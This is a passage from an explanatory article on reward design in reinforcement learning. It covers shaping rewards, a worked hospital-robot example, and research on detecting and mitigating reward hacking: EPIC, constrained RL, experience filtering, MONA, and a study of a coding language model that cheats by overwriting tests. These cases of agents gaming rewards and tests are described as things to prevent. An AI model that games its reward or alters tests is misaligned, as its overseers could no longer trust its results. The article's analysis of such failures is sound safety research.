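| Paid back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.2 million | 38.0 |
| Paid back after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.7 million | 37.5 |
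| Paid back after 1 step | 5.9 million | 35.7 |

"Average subtracted" means that they first subtracted the average curiosity reward from each curiosity reward, so that the final deduction was about zero on average. Without this step, the deduction can be very large: at γ = 0.995, a reward from 500 steps earlier adds about twelve times its original size. Forbes and colleagues think this teaches the agent to avoid states late in an episode, which are often near the goal. All the versions with a final deduction have the same best policy in theory, but one of them never solved the task.

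In a second test, the agent had to walk 13 steps around the edge of a cliff, and curiosity was only a distraction. An agent without it found the best route after about 500 episodes. An agent with ordinary curiosity took about 4,000 episodes to earn comparable rewards, while the versions with the average subtracted converged about as fast as the agent without curiosity.

### The agent's own estimates as the potential

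If the true value of a state is the ideal potential, the agent's current estimate of that value might be a good substitute. Adamczyk and colleagues multiply this estimate by η, a number the designer chooses, and use the result as the potential, which they update throughout training. The method requires changing one line of code and needs no knowledge of the task.

They prove that a table-based version converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The action values then settle at

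$$Q(s,a)=Q_0(s,a)-\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}V_0(s)$$

where $Q_0$ and $V_0$ are the original values of actions and states. The subtracted part is the same for all actions in a state, so the best policy survives.

For γ = 0.99, the proof guarantees convergence only for η up to 0.005. The experiments used much larger values, and an η of about 2 gave the best overall score across 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting and 10 million steps per run. Even the smallest non-zero value tested, 0.5, is covered only if γ is below one third. The method might still converge at these larger values, because the proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

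Some of the improvement at η = 2 could also come from learning three times as fast. When the estimates are stored in a simple table, multiplying them all by 1 + η turns the shaped update for the action that currently looks best into an ordinary update with a learning rate 1 + η times as large. This doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks.

### The original mistakes survive too

A shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged does so even when that policy is bad. Suppose the designer of the corridor treats the reward of 1 for each step forward as part of the task and adds a correct shaping reward. Pacing then returns 52 − Φ(s₀) and walking straight returns 20 − Φ(s₀), so pacing still has the higher return. In the boat race, if the designer added a shaping reward with a potential based on progress along the course, circling in the lagoon would still score more than finishing. The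 designer would have to replace the game's score to stop the circling.

A well-chosen potential could even make the problem worse. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the written reward. If that reward favours circling, the potential is high near the lagoon and leads the boat there sooner. Adamczyk and colleagues' method learns its potential from the written reward, so it would have this effect even if the designer made no further mistake.

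## How can a designer find and remove an unintended bonus?

Adding a correct shaping reward does not fix a faulty reward, so the designer has to find and remove the fault in the written reward. Much of this is arithmetic that the designer can do before training.

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine to a ward 20 metres down an empty corridor. At each step it can drive a metre forward, drive a metre back, stand still or switch itself off. The episode ends when it delivers the medicine, switches off or reaches 100 steps. Delivery gives a reward of 40 and is all the hospital wants. The designer adds three terms to help the robot learn:

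- progress: 1 for each metre forward and −0.5 for each metre back
- safety: 0.2 for each step on which the robot touches nobody
- energy: −0.1 for each metre driven

### Splitting the terms

The designer can split each reward term into a part that telescopes and a remainder, then identify what the remainder counts. The progress term gives 1 per metre forward and −0.5 per metre backward. Half the difference between these rewards, (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, multiplies the signed change in position, which telescopes. The remainder is half their sum, (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, for every metre travelled in either direction.

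| Term | Telescoping part | Remainder | What the remainder counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.75 × change in position | 0.25 per metre | Metres driven |
| Safety | None | 0.2 per step | Steps without contact |
| Energy | None | −0.1 per metre | Metres driven |

If the robot ends $x$ metres from its start after driving $m$ metres in $n$ steps, its return is therefore

$$G=0.75\,x+0.15\,m+0.2\,n+40\ \text{(if it delivers)}$$

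The designer added the energy term to penalize driving. But the progress term rewards the same metres, so the robot gains 0.15 in reward for each metre, even when it drives in the wrong direction half the time.

### Scripted policies and longer episodes

The designer can then write a few simple policies by hand, including ones that stall, loop or quit, and compute their returns at the usual time limit and at a much longer one.

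| Scripted policy | Return, limit of 100 steps | Return, limit of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly | 62 | 62 |
| Stand still | 20 | 200 |
| Pace over the first metre | 35 | 350 |
| Pace, then deliver on the last step | 90 | 405 |
| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 |

At 100 steps, direct delivery beats standing still, pacing and switching off, so a designer who scripted only those four would have approved the reward. The fault appears when the designer also scripts delivery at the last moment or raises the step limit. With 1,000 steps instead of 100, the pacing robot's progress total rises from 25 to 250 and its safety total from 20 to 200, while its energy total falls from −10 to −100. A term that keeps accumulating while the robot achieves nothing rewards delay if its total is positive and gives the robot a reason to quit if its total is negative.

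The designer should also repeat the calculations with the γ used in training. With γ = 0.99, direct delivery returns 53.1 and endless pacing returns 35.4, and direct delivery is the best policy. With γ = 0.999, endless pacing returns about 350. Someone who later raised γ to 0.999 to help the robot plan further ahead would therefore make endless pacing return more than direct delivery.

Both repairs are small. The progress term should subtract 1 for each metre moved back, and the safety term should give −0.2 for a step with contact and 0 otherwise, which keeps the same difference in reward between touching someone and not. The energy term can stay if the hospital cares about the battery. With these changes, direct delivery returns 58, standing still and switching off return 0, and last-minute delivery returns 50 at the short limit and −40 at the long one. Quitting would become the best choice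 only if the energy penalty exceeded 3 per metre.

Scripts cover only behaviour the designer has thought of, so logging each term's total for every training episode also helps, along with the episode's length and whether the robot delivered. Under the original reward, a robot that delivers at the last moment still delivers every time, and its return rises from 62 to 90, which looks like an improvement. The problem shows up in its progress total, which is 40 in a corridor only 20 metres long.

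### What similar checks found in driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. Four of the checks identify definite faults: shaping without a guarantee of safety, preferring an outcome that people agree is worse, tolerating too much risk, and loopholes that agents learn to exploit. The other four are warnings: a missing outcome, two terms that count the same outcome, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

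In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward clearly included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which both returns could be estimated, seven gave the crash the higher return. A progress term can easily cause this. If a whole trip earns 100 for progress and a crash costs 20, crashing halfway returns 50 − 20 = 30 and staying parked returns 0. The loop test can't find this fault, because the progress term adds up to zero over any loop. The scripted policies that a designer compares should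 therefore include one that fails halfway.

Raising the crash penalty to 60 makes parking preferable to a certain crash, but it leaves the reward very tolerant of risk. Knox and colleagues measure this by finding the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and parking have equal returns:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here 0 = 100p − 10(1 − p), so p = 1/11. The reward would approve of any car that crashed on fewer than ten trips out of eleven. For trips of 10 kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million before the reward demanded at least 100,000 kilometres per crash. The strictest of the nine published rewards would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as they estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say shouldn't be held to that standard.)

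If the penalty is huge, a clumsy agent could learn never to drive at all. To avoid this, a designer could give the agent a better starting policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found no blatant loops in the driving papers it reviewed, and suggests that trial and error had probably removed them. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward until the agent behaved well. But designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so a loophole that takes long training to find can survive the tuning. Computing the reward for scripted policies can reveal such a loophole sooner, because the test doesn't depend on what the agent has learned so far.

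They advise a designer who suspects a loophole to take a run that contains the odd behaviour, edit the behaviour out with as little change as possible, and compare the two returns. Removing one round trip from the hospital robot's last-minute delivery lowers its return by 0.7, so the reward favours pacing. Splitting the return by term shows which terms are responsible. Their checks for missing outcomes and for risk find faults that splitting would not.

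Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. Readers of the other nine couldn't have worked out what the rewards add up to. Without the step length, for example, they couldn't tell whether a bonus of 0.2 per step adds up to 2 per second (at ten steps per second) or 0.2 per second (at one). *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that driving research puts too little emphasis on designing the reward.

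### Comparing two rewards without their shaping

A reward learned by a neural network has no written terms to split. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, offer a way to compare two reward functions while ignoring any difference that telescopes. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

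$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a randomly drawn state, action and next state. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and adds the discounted average for leaving $s'$, which cancels any potential.

In the eleven-square corridor, with γ = 0.9, Φ equal to the square's number and all squares equally likely, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the step from 4 to 5 is 0.5. The average reward for a move to a random square is −0.5 from square 5, 0.5 from square 4 and −0.5 when the starting square is also random. The standard form of the step's reward is therefore 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.5 + 0.45 = 0, as it should be for a pure shaping term.

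EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of steps and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites.

EPIC measures the distance between two rewards, so it can show that a reward is good only if the designer already has a good one to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues say that designers rarely have one outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at it. That seems risky if the methods learned from the same people, who may all have rewarded steps towards the goal as if they were the goal.

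For a hand-written reward, the designer often has a reference, the reward before shaping. A distance well above 0 between the two rewards would show that the additions are not pure shaping. But a distance of 0 does not rule out a survival bonus, because the theory assumes endless, discounted tasks, in which a constant reward is a shaping reward. In a task that can end, the comparison has to include the absorbing state, where the bonus stops.

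Drawing next states at random also produces impossible steps, such as a jump from square 4 to square 9. A learned reward is not trained on such steps, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the reward's values for them are inaccurate.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return the agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is loose. For the corridor with two actions, γ = 0.99 and evenly spread steps, their general formula multiplies the distance by up to 387,200 times the size of the reward, so even a distance of 0.001 guarantees very little. In their experiments, however, the distance predicted the performance of trained policies.

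### Why passing every check is not a proof

Skalse and colleagues proved that, when policies can choose actions at random, a reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

Two rewards can put the outcomes of a task in the same order but put policies that mix those outcomes at random in different orders. Suppose that finishing a task, stopping halfway and never starting have true returns of 10, 2 and 0, and that the written reward gives them 10, 5 and 0. The order is the same under both. Now add a policy that finishes 30% of the time and otherwise never starts. It returns 3 under both rewards. Switching from this policy to stopping halfway raises the written return from 3 to 5 but lowers the true one from 3 to 2. Some mixture of finishing and never starting will produce this kind of mismatch unless the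 written return for stopping halfway is exactly 2.

A correct shaping reward is safe because it keeps the ranking identical.

The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets leave room to vary the probabilities a little in every direction.

For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, by contrast, there is always a second reward that isn't constant, doesn't produce the same ranking as the first and is still unhackable. All the deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. With only the three original policies, a written reward of 10, 0 and 0 would work, since it ignores one difference but doesn't reverse any. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's own reward is unhackable, however. A few scripts can prove that it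 is faulty, but it may still be unsafe if they find no fault.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimisation itself.

### Constraints instead of penalties

One way to limit the policies is to cap a behaviour at a fixed amount, instead of subtracting a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) applies this to a robot on a five-by-five floor with four patches of dirt. The robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to a bin, or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that look clean, and the robot's main reward is the change in that count.

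This reward adds up to the final count minus the first, so the robot can't gain reward from loops. The total is still wrong, because a hidden patch counts as clean. An agent trained on the sensor alone hid two patches and delivered none.

Osei then defines a cost of 1 for each patch that the robot hides, and 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that stops looking dirty is delivered, hidden or still on board, so

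$$\text{gain on the sensor}=\text{patches delivered}+\text{cost}$$

The second agent's reward subtracted twice the cost. Apart from shaping, its return therefore equaled the number of patches delivered minus the cost, even though the agent never received the true reward. It hid no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. According to the paper, it also abandoned no dirt, but the reported totals include a cost of 1, which suggests it ended the episode carrying a patch.

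The penalty may not be the only reason for the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents also worked on a single floor plan.

A penalty of 2 works here because hiding a patch gains only 1. If it gained 3, the robot would still net 1 for each patch it hid. A hard constraint limits the number of patches hidden or still on board at the end to some number K, for instance by disabling the rug after K − 1 uses, since one patch may still be on board. The robot then delivers at least as many patches as the gain on the sensor minus K in every episode. Osei derives this guarantee but doesn't train an agent under the constraint. The designer also has to know about the rug trick and be able to detect it to cap it.

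A designer can also shorten the time limit, which is a cruder constraint but doesn't require knowing how the agent exploits the reward. If the hospital robot had only 40 steps, delivering at the last moment under the original reward would return 69 instead of 90. Going straight there would still return 62, so the gain from delaying would shrink from 28 to 7 but not disappear.

### Refusing to learn from suspicious experience

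The other option is to control the optimisation. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) does this by filtering the experience that an agent learns from. The agent first learns to predict rewards and returns from data that contains no hacking. When a later step brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new step and one without. It scores both policies using the original agent's current predictions, and discards the step if including it lowers the score.

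In one grid world, the task is to move a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives a reward of 5 that encourages the agent to move the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this tile starts to neglect the box, so the copy scores low under the agent's existing predictions. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary training led to reward hacking.

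It is less clear how much of this is due to the filter. Agents trained on frozen reward predictions, with no filter, matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the predictions contained errors. The filter also made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The method is poorly suited to bonuses that accumulate. A reward predictor would correctly predict the hospital robot's 0.2 per step, so the check would never begin. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit using the boat race example. If the predictor has already learned to predict reward for the points that the boat collects by circling, the filter won't reject the circling. They recommend combining their method with better reward design, including potential-based shaping.

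### Optimising one step at a time

A bonus can't accumulate if the agent never adds up future rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this idea. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent maximises its return, but at step $i$ a MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

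This would fix the hospital robot even with its original, faulty reward. Driving forward earns an immediate 1.1, standing still earns 0.2 and driving back earns −0.4, so the robot goes straight to the ward. The approval matters when the right action has a low immediate reward, for example if the robot has to reverse to get around a trolley. A good overseer would approve of reversing only in that case.

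Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where ordinary reinforcement learning led agents to hack the reward over several steps. MONA prevented this in all three, without any extra ability to detect it.

MONA limits an agent's capability. The agent gets its foresight from the overseer, so it won't learn a good plan that the overseer can't recognise as good. The MONA paper gives the example of "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Top players took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. The paper does not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, and presents it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer judge safely.

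### Partial credit for passing tests

Making a reward denser may not reduce hacking, although some developers expect it to because it leaves the model less room to cheat. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared two rewards for a small language model that was learning to solve programming problems and could cheat by overwriting the tests. The model was rewarded either only for passing every test or in proportion to the share of tests it passed. Hacking took hold slightly later with the proportional reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the rates of hacking were nearly the same by the end of training.

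The delay may come from how training credits each response relative to others. Partial credit raises the average reward of honest attempts, so a successful hack has a smaller advantage. If honest attempts average 0.2 under the strict reward and 0.5 under the proportional one, a hack that gets the full 1 beats that average by 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. The hack still scores higher under both rewards, which would explain why partial credit didn't stop it.

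Wong and colleagues call the proportional reward dense, but the model receives it only once per response, after it has finished writing. A program that passes seven of ten tests gets 0.7, regardless of how many lines or reasoning steps the model wrote. The comparison is therefore about how finely to grade an outcome, and gives no evidence on rewards that accumulate. Reward would accumulate if a coding agent ran the tests after each of 20 edits and received the share passed every time. An agent that reached 0.7 on its first edit and never improved would still collect 14. Rewarding the change in the share after each edit instead would limit the total to at most 1.
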